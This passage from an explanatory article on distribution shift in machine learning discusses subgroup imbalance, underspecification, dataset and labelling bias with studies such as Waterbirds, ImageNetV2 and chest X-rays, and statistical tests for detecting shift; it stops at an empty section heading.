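The worst-group loss is also an upper bound on the deployment loss under one type of shift. Yang and colleagues describe the deployment distribution as a mixture of the same groups in new, unknown proportions. R(f, Q) is then a weighted average of the group losses, so it cannot exceed the worst-group loss, whatever the proportions are. The bound may not hold if the images within a group change, or if deployment includes a group that was not in the training data.

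Average accuracy can be much higher than accuracy in the worst group. In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) report that standard training on Waterbirds reached 84.7% accuracy on average and 51.1% in the worst group. Yang and colleagues report 69.1% worst-group accuracy for standard training on the same data. They tried sixteen settings for each method and chose among them by accuracy on the worst class, which may explain some of the difference.

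Worst-group accuracy is also harder to estimate than average accuracy, because it is often measured on a small group. If a model gets 70% of 56 test images right, the margin of error is about 12 points. When several groups have noisy scores, the lowest score tends to be below that group's true accuracy, because a group can score lowest partly by chance.

### Four kinds of imbalance

Waterbirds has more than one imbalance. Landbirds are much more common than waterbirds, and land backgrounds are more common than water. To separate such effects, Yang and colleagues divide an input into core features, which represent the label, and attributes such as the background. Bayes' rule then gives:

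P(y | x) = [P(core | y) / P(core)] · [P(a | y, core) / P(a | core)] · P(y)

The first factor is the evidence from the bird, which is assumed to stay the same in deployment. The second is the evidence from the background, and the third is how common the label is. Different imbalances in the training data distort the last two factors.

Yang and colleagues trained over 10,000 models to compare 20 learning methods on 12 data sets of images, text and medical records. They measured how much the newer methods improved on standard training when nobody had recorded the attributes:

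| Kind of shift | Problem in the training data | Effect of newer methods on worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | An attribute is linked to a label | Consistent gains |
| Class imbalance | One label is much rarer than another | Consistent gains |
| Attribute imbalance | One attribute is much rarer than another | Little gain |
| Attribute generalization | Some attributes never appear | No gain, and sometimes a loss |

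A method that works on Waterbirds may therefore not help with a data set that has a different imbalance. This matters when choosing a benchmark because the usual term for a change in group proportions, "subpopulation shift", covers all four rows.

Developers usually save several versions of a model during training and keep the one that scores best on a validation set. The metric used to choose the version also affected the results. Across six data sets, choosing by overall accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 15 points below that of the best available version. Choosing by accuracy on the worst class reduced the gap to 1.8 points and required no information about attributes.

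But worst-group accuracy can mislead when used alone. Yang and colleagues found that, on some data sets, models with higher worst-group accuracy had lower precision in their worst class. For example, a chest X-ray model can find more cases of a rare disease by flagging more patients, including more healthy ones.

The last row of the table is the support problem from the lender example, in which whole kinds of case are missing. Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020), in *BREEDS*, created this problem deliberately by grouping the classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into broader categories. A model might learn "dog" from poodles and terriers and then be tested on Dalmatians. The models' accuracy fell by more than 30% in most cases, while crowd workers' accuracy fell very little on a similar test. The comparison somewhat favours the workers, because they chose between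 two categories at a time and the models chose among 13 or more. Yang and colleagues later found that pretraining on larger and more varied image collections consistently improved worst-group accuracy, perhaps because fewer kinds of image were then entirely new to the models.

### When several rules fit the data

Extra records don't help if two rules fit them equally well. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution.

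One of their examples is a simple epidemic model with two unknowns, the rate β at which an infected person infects others and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. At first, infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts reveal this difference but not β and D separately. A growth rate of 0.2 per day fits β = 0.3 and D = 10 as well as it fits β = 0.7 and D = 2. Under the standard formula for the epidemic's peak, about 30% of the population would be infected at once in the first case and less than 5% in the second. Counting early infections more precisely would improve the estimate of the growth rate but would not show which forecast is right.

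To look for the same ambiguity in neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights, among other things. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and a copy's score on the ordinary images poorly predicted its score on the pixelated ones.

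They found similar ties elsewhere:

- Two models for detecting diabetic eye disease gave similarly reliable probabilities for four familiar types of camera but differed on a fifth type that was absent from training.
- A set of 1,000 genetic scores for predicting eye pressure performed about equally well on British test data. Their performance varied far more on people outside that group, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.135.
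- Versions of BERT, an early language model, scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on a test of judging whether sentences have similar meanings. But the correlation between the gender each version associated with an occupation and the actual share of women in it ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

D'Amour and colleagues separate underspecification from what they call structural failure, in which the training distribution itself favors the wrong rule. The waterbird on land is an example of structural failure, because the best prediction under P is "landbird". Jiang and colleagues group both problems under selection bias. Identically trained models should all share a structural defect, whereas underspecification makes them differ, so one practical test is to retrain a model with several seeds and compare the copies on cases from deployment.

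The test can easily mislead, though. Average accuracy on the pixelated images fell 56 percentage points to 19.7%, and all 50 copies shared most of that loss. The differences between seeds show that the training data left something undecided, but they account for little of the lost accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues point out that changing the seed explores only a small part of the set of possible models, so the data may leave more undecided than these differences show. Copies that agree could still have learned the same arbitrary solution, for instance because they share a simplicity bias.

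### Training data without counterexamples

Removing the 240 mismatched images from the Waterbirds training set leaves only landbirds on land and waterbirds on water. A rule based on the background and a rule based on the bird are then both right on every training image. A test set of any size drawn the same way cannot distinguish the two rules, because they give the same answer on every image in it.

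Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, trained models on this version and then tested them on all four groups. An ordinary ensemble of two models, which had both learned the same rule, classified 34.8% of the worst group correctly, less than the 50% expected from random guessing.

Their own method, DivDis, requires some unlabelled images from the deployment distribution. It trains a network with two outputs that must both fit the training labels, while making their predictions on the new images as close to statistically independent as possible. One output can then learn to rely on the bird and the other on the background. A person labels 16 of the images on which the outputs disagree most, and the method keeps whichever output gets more of them right. Worst-group accuracy rose to 82.4%. The improvement depended on new combinations of bird and background, and a few labels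 for them, which the training set did not contain.

Daniels and colleagues call the share of deployment cases on which two rules disagree the "mix rate". DivDis assumes that the rules' predictions are independent, so it works best when they disagree about half the time. Daniels and colleagues propose an alternative, ACE, which needs only a minimum value for the mix rate and trains its outputs to disagree on that share of the new cases. ACE did better than DivDis when this minimum was close to the actual mix rate, but did poorly when the actual rate was below the minimum. They also warn that the outputs can disagree about an unrelated feature, in which case neither output might follow the intended rule.

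Even when such a method finds the candidate rules, it needs outside information to choose between them. Lee and colleagues also used images that combine a handwritten digit with a vehicle. In training, every 0 came with a car and every 1 with a truck. When the test images mixed the pairs freely, existing methods scored no higher than 50%, which is what a model would get by reading only the digits. Lee and colleagues counted this as failure because they wanted the model to recognise vehicles, but the training data fit both tasks equally well, and other users, such as a postal service, would have wanted it to read the digits.

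### What makes a correlation spurious

Statisticians generally call a correlation spurious if it is not causal, meaning that it arose by chance or because some third variable affects both quantities. Machine-learning researchers rarely use the word this way. Bell and Wang examined 287 papers on the subject and found that only 12 relied on a causal definition. The most common reason for calling a correlation spurious, given in 126 papers, was that it would not hold on unseen data. Other reasons were that the feature was irrelevant to the task (104 papers), that relying on it would be harmful (80), and that a human would not use it (53). A paper could count in more than one group.

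Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is "rarely a property of the data itself" and depends more often on what a developer or user intends. They criticise the 2024 version of Jiang and colleagues' survey for treating backgrounds and textures as non-essential features, and they note that Waterbirds is likewise based on the assumption that the background is irrelevant. But if 95% of waterbirds in some region appear near water, the background is useful evidence for a birdwatcher when the bird is hard to see.

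A correlation can also be useful without being causal. Bell and Wang point out that the brightness of the night and the height of the tide are related only because both depend on the moon. Changing the brightness would not change the tide, but a model could still use it to predict the tide. Researchers also cannot avoid the problem by requiring a correlation to hold in every distribution. Every correlation would then count as spurious, because someone can always construct a distribution in which it fails.

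These arguments show that the training data alone aren't enough to determine whether a correlation is misleading. Anyone who counts the images in the Waterbirds training set will get the same figure of 0.87, but whether that correlation is misleading depends on Q, and therefore on where someone decides to use the model.

But once a developer specifies that the model will sort photographs from a particular zoo, how often waterbirds there appear against land is a matter of fact, even for people who disagree about what a bird classifier should use. Bell and Wang's further claim that spuriousness is "in the eye of the beholder" therefore doesn't follow. Chance correlations depend even less on anyone's intentions, because a link between the moon and air quality that vanishes in the next sample from the same source was no use for prediction.

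The objection that a correlation is harmful is different, because a correlation can hold in deployment and still be unacceptable. For example, a model might resolve a pronoun in a sentence about a doctor by assuming that doctors are men, which might exploit a real difference in employment. If the proportion of doctors who are men were the same in training and in use, a comparison of P and Q would find no shift, but the model would still resolve the pronoun incorrectly when the doctor is a woman.

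## How differences in gathering, measuring and labelling change the data

Selection and chance affect which cases end up in a data set. But two teams that record the same cases can still produce different data, because they may use different cameras, order different medical tests or disagree about what counts as spam.

### True values and recorded values

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, separate the true input X and label Y from the recorded versions, X* and Y*. A model receives only X*, whose distribution depends on two things:

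P(x*) = Σ P(x) · P(x* | x)

The sum runs over every possible true input. P(x) describes the population, and P(x* | x) describes the recording process by giving the chance that a case with true input x appears in the data as x*. A change in either one can shift P(x*). Storkey's map g is the special case in which a given true input always produces the same recorded input.

Leest and colleagues give the example of a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. One input is how much each subscriber has listened recently, which the company calculates by joining a table of users to a table of listening events. If some identifiers don't match, the join fails for those users and the software fills in a zero, so regular listeners appear inactive.

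Some invented figures show how closely this can resemble a real change. Suppose 20% of subscribers are inactive and 60% of them leave, compared with 10% of active subscribers. One month, the share recorded as inactive jumps to 60%. Either more people have stopped listening, or the join has failed for half of the active subscribers:

| | Recorded as inactive | Share of those who leave | Share of all subscribers who leave |
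|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| More people stop listening | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| The join fails | 60% | 27% | 20% |

The recorded inputs have the same distribution in the last two rows, so analysing the inputs alone cannot distinguish them. In both cases, the old model would predict that 40% of subscribers will leave, which is twice the true figure if the join has failed. The failed join also looks like concept shift, because the chance of leaving given the recorded input has dropped from 60% to 27%, although nobody's behaviour has changed.

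The company can rule out the second row once it learns who left, but these labels don't prove that the join failed. If 60% of subscribers had really stopped listening, and a new discount had cut their chance of leaving to 27%, the recorded inputs and labels would have the same joint distribution as under the failed join. To tell the two apart, the company needs information from outside the data set, such as a log of unmatched identifiers or a separate count of songs played.

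The distinction matters because a change in the population may call for retraining, while a failed join needs repair. If the company retrained the model on the faulty records, the model would learn that inactive subscribers have a 27% chance of leaving, and it would be wrong again as soon as an engineer fixed the join. Leest and colleagues also found that methods for estimating a model's performance can give wrong estimates when they assume the wrong kind of change.

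Some changes in how data are recorded are easy to reverse. Hospitals in different countries record blood glucose in different units, so the same blood sample may read 90 in one and 5 in another. A model trained on one unit would not work on the other, but dividing the larger reading by 18 converts it. But when a subscriber's listening is recorded as zero, no formula can recover the true amount, because many different amounts were recorded as zero.

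The usual lists of causes do not always separate the two kinds of change. For example, Tamang and colleagues put image resolution and background together under "change in the domain", although resolution is part of the recording process and a new background usually means that the photographer went somewhere else.

### Recognising where an image came from

If several image collections were all fair samples of the visual world, no one could tell which one a picture came from. Torralba and Efros (2011) tested this in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*. They trained a simple classifier to name the source of an image, using 1,000 images from each of 12 popular collections. On new images, the best version was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing.

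Some of this was unsurprising, since the collections had different purposes. One contained household objects photographed in a laboratory against a black background. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the experiment with cropped pictures of cars from five collections. The classifier correctly identified the source of 61% of the cars, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. One collection had many side views, another had many racing cars, and a third had many cars partly hidden behind other objects.

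These differences also affected how well models recognised objects. Torralba and Efros trained models to find images containing cars and scored them by average precision, which measures how well a model ranks images with cars above images without them. The average score was 53.4 when the training and test images came from the same collection and 27.5 when they came from different ones.

Individual results are harder to interpret because some collections are easier than others. Models trained to find people in ImageNet did better on average on the other collections than on ImageNet, mainly because two of the others were easy. These differences in difficulty don't affect the comparison between 53.4 and 27.5, because each collection has equal weight as a test set in both averages.

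A collection also needs images that do not contain the object, and these also vary between collections. When Torralba and Efros tested car and person detectors against such images pooled from six collections, performance fell by 15% to 22% for three of the collections. A car detector may mistake another kind of object for a car if it never saw that kind in training.

Developers later built much larger collections from the web, partly to get more variety. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game of guessing which collection an image came from with three of them: YFCC, which comes from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and CC and DataComp, which pair web images with text. A neural network trained on a million images from each collection identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. Across every combination of three out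 of six collections, accuracy ranged from 62.8% to 92.7%. Twenty volunteers with a background in machine learning averaged 45.4% on the first three collections, even though they could browse labelled examples without a time limit.

Liu and He then tested whether the network was just memorising images by dividing YFCC at random into three fake collections. The network could memorise which training images belonged to which collection, but it scored about 33% on new images, no better than chance. The real collections must therefore differ in ways that carry over to images the network hasn't seen.

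The researchers degraded all the images before training to test for traces of image compression or colour processing. Accuracy was still 78.1% with heavy blurring and 75.1% with heavy noise, but fell to 68.4% when they shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels. They also reused the network's internal features to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. Accuracy was 27.7%, against 6.7% for a network with random weights, so the network had learned something about the content of images. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) reports that networks could almost always still identify the source from reduced representations of the images, such as object outlines or the boxes around objects.

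Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, suspect a simpler explanation, that the networks detect traces left by resizing. They point out that even a tiny network in Liu and He's study, with only 7,000 parameters, scored 72.4%, far above the human volunteers. The collections differ in their typical image resolution, and developers resize all images to a common size before training. Resizing a large image leaves different traces from resizing a small one. Saleknia and Sabokrou found that networks could identify the source even of computer-generated images with no meaningful content, so these traces alone can be enough.

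They propose measuring differences in content without training on the source labels. They use DINOv2, a model trained to give similar descriptions to different crops and versions of the same image, and sort its descriptions into as many clusters as there are collections. The clusters matched the collections only slightly better than chance, so they conclude that earlier work greatly overstated differences in content.

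The clustering result is weaker evidence than the computer-generated images. Clustering finds the most prominent divisions among images, which need not be the ones that separate the collections. Suppose half of the images in each of two collections show people, but 90% of one collection was taken indoors and 90% of the other outdoors. If the algorithm separates images with people from those without, the clusters will match the collections no better than chance, although a classifier could use the setting to identify the correct collection for 90% of the images. The results from outlines and boxes also suggest that some differences in content remain, although the software that drew them could be sensitive to resolution.

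If a classifier can tell with high accuracy which of two collections an image came from, the collections differ, so statisticians use such classifiers to test for distribution shift. The test does not identify the cause of the difference, which could be that the photographers chose different subjects or that a website saved the files at a different size.

### Rebuilding ImageNet

Another way to study how collection affects data is to repeat the collection. The makers of ImageNet searched the web for images of each category and paid crowd workers to confirm what the images showed. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, followed the same procedure as closely as they could to build a new test set of 10,000 images, now known as ImageNetV2.

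"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" built a new test set whose images were meant to be as easy to recognise as the old ones. It measured the selection frequency, the share of crowd workers who agree that an image shows a given category, for images in the original test set and new candidates from Flickr. It then chose candidates so that the selection frequencies in each category matched. Existing models were still 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new test set.

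Models that scored higher on the original test set generally scored higher on the new one too. This is evidence against one possible cause of the drop, that researchers had overfitted their models to the original test set by using it for years. Recht and colleagues also made a version from the candidate images with the highest selection frequencies. Models did slightly better on it than on the original, so the choice of images could remove the whole drop.

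Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in matching new images to the original ImageNet images by selection frequency. A selection frequency based on a few workers is a noisy estimate of how often people in general would select the image. The original images had already passed ImageNet's filter, while the new candidates included many poor ones, so a new image was more likely than an original to have a given selection frequency by luck.

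Suppose every image is either good or poor, and 90% of people would select a good image while 50% would select a poor one. Good images make up 80% of the original set and 20% of the new candidates. Ten workers look at each image, and the team matches images that seven of them selected. By Bayes' rule, about 66% of the matched originals are good, but only 11% of the matched candidates are. On average, 76% of people would select the matched originals and 54% would select the matched candidates, although both have an observed score of 70%. Asking more workers about each image would fix this, but adding more images would not.

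Engstrom and colleagues estimated that, after correcting for this effect, only 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop remained, give or take 1.5 points. The models are less accurate on ImageNetV2, but mostly because the new images are harder to recognise than the matching suggested. The correction does not identify the cause of the remaining 3.6 points, which could reflect changes in the photographs on Flickr, details of the original procedure that nobody could reproduce, or some overfitting.

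### Choosing images by caption or by sight

Shirali and Hardt (2023), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, deliberately changed how images were selected. They started with a version of LAION that has 400 million pairs of images and accompanying text from the web. They selected images using only the text, which had to contain the name of an ImageNet category and closely match the category's dictionary definition. The resulting dataset, LAIONet, has 822,000 images from 915 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

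Models trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 percentage points less accurate on LAIONet than on ImageNet when every category counted equally. Accuracy fell by another 5 to 10 points when Shirali and Hardt weighted each category by how often it appears in LAIONet, partly because the models did worse on common objects.

A caption can mention a goldfish that the picture doesn't show, so wrong labels might explain some of this drop. Shirali and Hardt checked whether LAIONet was harder by testing CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Its accuracy differed by only 2% between the two data sets. They acknowledge that this comparison may favour LAIONet, because they had used CLIP's text component to select LAIONet's images.

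A clearer difference was variety. In almost two-thirds of the categories, LAIONet's images were significantly less alike than ImageNet's, and the models tended to do worse in the categories where LAIONet was more varied. Shirali and Hardt attribute this to what the selector could see. If selection depends only on the text t, then among images with the same text, the chosen ones have the same distribution as the rest:

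P(x | t, S = 1) = P(x | t)

This fails if a person looks at the image before deciding. Suppose 100 photographs have the caption "goldfish", and the fish is clear in 50 and half hidden in the other 50. Selecting by caption keeps all 100. Workers who look at the images might accept 45 of the clear ones and 15 of the others, so 75% of the resulting data set is clear. The data set then makes goldfish look more uniform than they are, even though each worker did the job correctly.

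Three further findings support this explanation. The versions of ImageNetV2 with lower selection frequencies, where workers' approval of the images had less influence, were more like LAIONet. Some original ImageNet captions matched their category so poorly that a text search would probably not have selected the images. When Shirali and Hardt searched LAION for captions similar to those of ImageNet images, the pictures they found were more varied than ImageNet's.

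However, LAION's images were also selected partly by their content. Its makers discarded image-text pairs with low CLIP similarity scores, so unusual pictures may have been less likely to be included. The equation above describes only how Shirali and Hardt chose images from LAION, so it leaves out this earlier filter. If the CLIP filter removed unusual pictures, LAIONet understates the variety of images on the web, and ImageNet is even less typical than it appears in the comparison.

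### Hospitals and their measurements

Medical records often contain traces of where they were produced. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They tested the networks on new images from both places and on images from Indiana University.

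They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model scores a random patient with pneumonia higher than a random patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A network trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those sources but 0.815 on the images from Indiana.

The rate of pneumonia in the two training sources was about 34% at Mount Sinai and 1% at the National Institutes of Health. Predicting pneumonia for every Mount Sinai image and none of the others would give an AUC of 0.861. The networks were able to use this shortcut, because a network trained to recognise the source was right for more than 99.9% of images. One clue to the source was the metal marker that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right.

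To see whether the difference in rates mattered, Zech and colleagues drew training samples that varied only in how common pneumonia was at each source. When the rates were equal, the network performed about as well in Indiana as on the training sources. When one source had ten times the rate of the other, the network did better on new images from the training sources, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana. The spurious correlation arose from a combination of the recording process, which includes the marker and the X-ray machine, and the rate of pneumonia among the patients. Relying on that correlation would improve the network's score in a test on the original two sources.

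Hospitals also differ in which measurements they take. Doctors usually order a test because something worries them, so whether a patient was tested can help predict the outcome, whatever the result. Suppose a hospital has 100 severely ill patients, of whom 30% will die, and 900 others, of whom 2% will. Doctors give a blood test to all of the severely ill patients and to 100 of the others. Of the 200 patients tested, 32 (16%) die. If the hospital starts testing everyone and outcomes stay the same, the death rate among tested patients falls to 4.8%. A model that learned from the earlier data to predict deaths only from whether a patient was tested would then predict more than three times as many deaths as occur.

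Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) call a change in doctors' testing habits a clinical presence shift in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*. They distinguish the measurements doctors could have taken from the ones actually taken. In the recorded data, such a change can look like covariate shift and concept shift at once.

Jeanselme and colleagues studied this with the records of 31,692 intensive-care patients at one American hospital. The models used 21 kinds of laboratory test from the first 24 hours to predict how long patients would survive afterwards. Among patients who went on to do well, those who arrived at a weekend had fewer kinds of test than those who arrived on a weekday. The researchers trained each model once on weekday patients and once on an equal number of weekend patients, then tested both versions on the same set of weekend patients.

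They scored the models with the C-index, roughly the share of patient pairs that a model ranks in the right order of survival. The difference in C-index between the two versions measures how well a model transfers from weekdays to weekends. For survival over the next seven days, the difference was 0.032 for a model that ignored whether and when tests took place, and 0.014 for the team's own model, DeepJoint, which also learns to predict the next test and its timing.

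Developers often discard testing patterns, hoping that the model will transfer better. Jeanselme and colleagues conclude that this makes transfer worse, but their results are mixed. For survival over 30 days, the difference was 0.020 for the model that ignored testing patterns and 0.022 for one that counted tests. The standard deviations were about 0.01, as large as many of the gaps between methods. Patients who arrive at weekends may also differ from weekday patients, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of testing habits. The results give little reason to think that discarding the patterns helps, but they don't firmly establish that DeepJoint is better.

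### Volunteers with cameras

Many records of wild plants and animals come from volunteers, who decide where to go, what to photograph and how. *DivShift* (Sierra, Gillespie and colleagues, 2024) uses over 7 million plant photographs uploaded to the app iNaturalist from the west coast of North America. About 90% came from land that people had heavily modified. Wilderness covers about 48% of the region, but only 140,000 of the photographs were taken there.

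Sierra and colleagues divided the images in several ways and trained a species-identification model on each part. They then compared each model's accuracy on the other part with its accuracy on held-out images from the part it was trained on. "Casual" observers had fewer than 50 confirmed observations, and "engaged" observers had more than 1,000. The City Nature Challenge is an annual event in which volunteers try to record as many species as possible.

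| Trained on | Tested on | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Casual observers | Engaged observers | −23.1 |
| Engaged observers | Casual observers | +4.9 |
| City Nature Challenge | Rest of the year | −17.9 |
| Rest of the year | City Nature Challenge | +1.9 |
| Wilderness | Heavily modified land | −35.3 |
| Heavily modified land | Wilderness | −11.3 |
| California | Baja California Sur | −39.9 |
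| British Columbia | Washington | −8.9 |

A model trained on casual observers' photographs did much worse on engaged observers' photographs, but a model trained on engaged observers' photographs did slightly better on casual observers' ones. Larger models were more accurate overall, but the drop in accuracy from casual to engaged observers' photographs stayed at about 23 points.

Sierra and colleagues attribute the casual model's poor results to lower image quality and suggest that developers consider discarding photographs from people with fewer than 50 observations. Their experiment does not establish this explanation, because the model trained on engaged observers' images also had 3.5 times as much data (about 2.3 million confirmed images, compared with 0.66 million from casual observers). Engaged observers also tend to visit more habitats and record more species, so the two sets of images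 differ in which plants they show as well as in how people photographed them. A fairer test of quality would use equal numbers of images of the same species from each group.

Some of the measured drops in accuracy may also be overstated. Volunteers often upload several photographs of one plant, and Sierra and colleagues split the data by photograph, so the same plant could appear in both the training and test images. As with the handwriting on the envelopes, this can inflate a model's score on its own part of the data and so exaggerate the drop on other parts. The researchers list this as a limitation and add that their method can't determine which bias caused a change in accuracy.

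### The people who write the labels

Labels depend on who assigns them. Torralba and Efros note that one person may call something "grass" and another "lawn". For a given input, the chance of each recorded label is:

P(y* | x) = Σ P(y | x) · P(y* | x, y)

The sum runs over the possible true labels, and the last factor describes the annotators. If one company's annotators mark borderline comments as abusive and another's do not, the recorded labels show concept shift even when the comments are identical. If a fifth of comments are borderline, a model that exactly reproduces the first company's labels will agree with the second company's only 80% of the time. There may be no true label for the borderline comments, since the two companies might have different rules.

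Ordinary labelling mistakes can also distort an evaluation, especially for a rare class. Suppose 1% of comments are truly abusive and annotators mislabel 2% of comments of either kind. In 10,000 comments, they correctly mark 98 as abusive and wrongly mark another 198. A perfect model would flag the 100 truly abusive comments, but only 98 of those are among the 296 labelled abusive, so it would appear to miss two-thirds of the class. If the developer hired more careful annotators, the model's apparent performance would improve without any change to the model or the comments.

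Annotators sometimes write the inputs as well as the labels. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three language-understanding data sets in which crowd workers had written questions or sentences. A few workers often write most of the examples in such data sets. Models did better when the input included the worker's ID, and they could identify the most productive workers from their writing alone. They often did worse on examples by workers who had written none of the training data.

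A random split hides a model's dependence on particular annotators' habits, because the same people write examples for both the training and test sets. Geva and colleagues therefore recommend using different annotators for each set. Even then, all the annotators may share habits that come from their instructions or from being paid to write test questions. People who type questions into a chatbot for their own purposes may write quite differently.

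## Testing whether two data sets differ

Once a model is in use, its developer has the training data and a set of inputs from deployment, usually without labels. Two random samples differ a little even when they come from the same distribution. The two-sample problem is to decide whether the two sets differ by more than chance would then produce. Without labels, the developer can compare only the inputs, and so tests whether Q(x) equals P(x).

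### False alarms and power

A test reduces the two batches to one number, the test statistic, which tends to be larger when the distributions differ. The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least that large when there is no shift. A developer who reports a shift whenever the p-value is below 0.05 will raise a false alarm in 5% of the cases where nothing has changed.

Power is the probability that the test detects a shift when there is one. It depends on the false alarm rate, which the developer chooses, and on the size of the shift, the number of records and the choice of test. If a test has low power, its failure to find a shift is weak evidence that there isn't one.

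### Comparing one feature at a time

For a single numerical feature, such as a patient's age, the usual choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test. For every value z, it compares the share of training records at or below z, F_P(z), with the same share of deployment records, F_Q(z). The statistic is the largest gap:

D = max over z of |F_P(z) − F_Q(z)|

If 40% of the training patients but only 25% of the deployment patients are 50 or younger, D is at least 0.15. With 200 records in each batch, D exceeds about 0.14 by chance alone only 5% of the time, so the test detects a shift.

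Most data sets have many features, and a developer who runs 100 such tests when nothing has shifted will get about five false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so the developer reports a shift only if the smallest p-value is below 0.0005. This keeps the overall false alarm rate at or below 5%, even if the features are related. However, the gap needed to report a shift rises to about 0.20, so the test would miss the change in age.

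Testing features separately also misses changes in how they combine. Suppose half of a bank's applicants are young and half own a car. In the training data only the young applicants own cars, and in deployment only the old ones do. Each feature still splits the applicants in half, so D between the two distributions is zero for both features, and testing more records would not reveal the change.

### Comparing whole records

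Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the features together. It uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two records are. A common kernel equals 1 for identical records and falls towards 0 as they get further apart. The statistic is:

MMD² = average similarity within the training batch + average similarity within the deployment batch − 2 × average similarity between the batches

If both batches come from one distribution, records are as similar between batches as within them, so the expected value is zero. For the bank, the kernel can equal 1 if two applicants match on both features and 0 otherwise. Each batch contains two equally common types of applicant, so the average similarity within each is 0.5. No training applicant matches any deployment applicant, so the similarity between batches is 0. MMD² is therefore 1, and the test detects the change that the KS tests missed.

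A permutation test then shows whether chance could explain the value. The developer pools all the records and many times splits them at random into two batches of the original sizes, recalculating MMD² each time. If 10 of 999 random splits give a value at least as large as the original, the p-value is (10 + 1)/(999 + 1), or about 0.01. The test works because, if there is no shift, every way of splitting the records into the two batches is equally likely.

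MMD can miss a shift if the kernel measures the wrong kind of similarity. For example, a kernel that compares pixels may treat two photographs of the same dog in different positions as dissimilar, because almost every pixel differs. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) note in *Failing Loudly* that kernel tests lose power as the number of features grows. MMD is also slow on large data sets, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of records.

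### The domain classifier test

A developer can train a model to find the difference instead of choosing a measure of similarity. The developer splits each batch in half, trains a domain classifier on the first halves to tell training records from deployment records, and tests it on the second halves. Researchers also call this a classifier two-sample test (*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, 2016). Torralba and Efros, and later Liu and He, applied the same idea to several image collections at once.

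Suppose the classifier assigns 116 of 200 held-out records to the right data set, an accuracy of 58%. With no shift, it could only guess, and its expected accuracy would be 50%, with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5/200), or 3.5 points. The result is 8 points above chance, a z-score of about 2.3. Guessing would produce a result at least this far from 50%, in either direction, just under 3% of the time, so the shift is statistically significant at the 5% level.

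This result was partly lucky. The test reports a shift only if the classifier labels at least 115 of the 200 held-out records correctly, and a classifier whose true accuracy is 58% does so only about 59% of the time. With 800 held-out records, the test would detect the same shift over 99% of the time.

The test uses half of the records to train the classifier, which may not learn a real difference if it has too few records or is poorly suited to the data. Counting correct answers also discards information, because a correct guess made with 51% confidence counts as much as one made with 99%. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) uses the classifier's probabilities instead. With batches of equal size, the classifier's odds that a record came from deployment estimate the density ratio Q(x)/P(x). A test based on these odds approximates the likelihood ratio test, which is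 the most powerful test when both distributions are known.

The loss of power from using accuracy may be modest. Ramdas (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, studied the simple case of two normal distributions that can differ only in their means. The accuracy test's power improved at the best possible rate, but may be lower than the best test's by a small constant factor.

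### Testing the model's own outputs

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) introduced a test for detecting a shift that uses only the deployed model's predictions. These predictions reduce an image with thousands of pixels to a few numbers.

The method is designed for label shift, under which the model makes each kind of mistake at the same rate as before. The share of cases that receive a prediction ŷ is therefore:

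Q(ŷ) = Σ P(ŷ | y) · Q(y)

The sum runs over the true labels, and the values of P(ŷ | y) form the confusion matrix. The earlier hospital classifier flags 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, so it flags 18% of all patients if 10% are ill and 26% if 20% are ill. The hospital can therefore notice the change from the share of patients flagged, without diagnosing anyone.

The model doesn't have to be accurate, but its confusion matrix must be invertible, meaning that different label proportions always produce different proportions of predictions. A classifier that flagged 30% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones would flag 30% of patients no matter how many were ill.

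When the shift is not label shift, the test may still detect it, but this is not guaranteed. Many different inputs produce the same output, so the inputs can change while the distribution of outputs stays the same. A change in outputs can have more than one cause. The share of flagged patients would also rise from 18% to 26% if a new scanner caused the classifier to flag 19% of healthy patients instead of 10%.

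### Which tests detect the most

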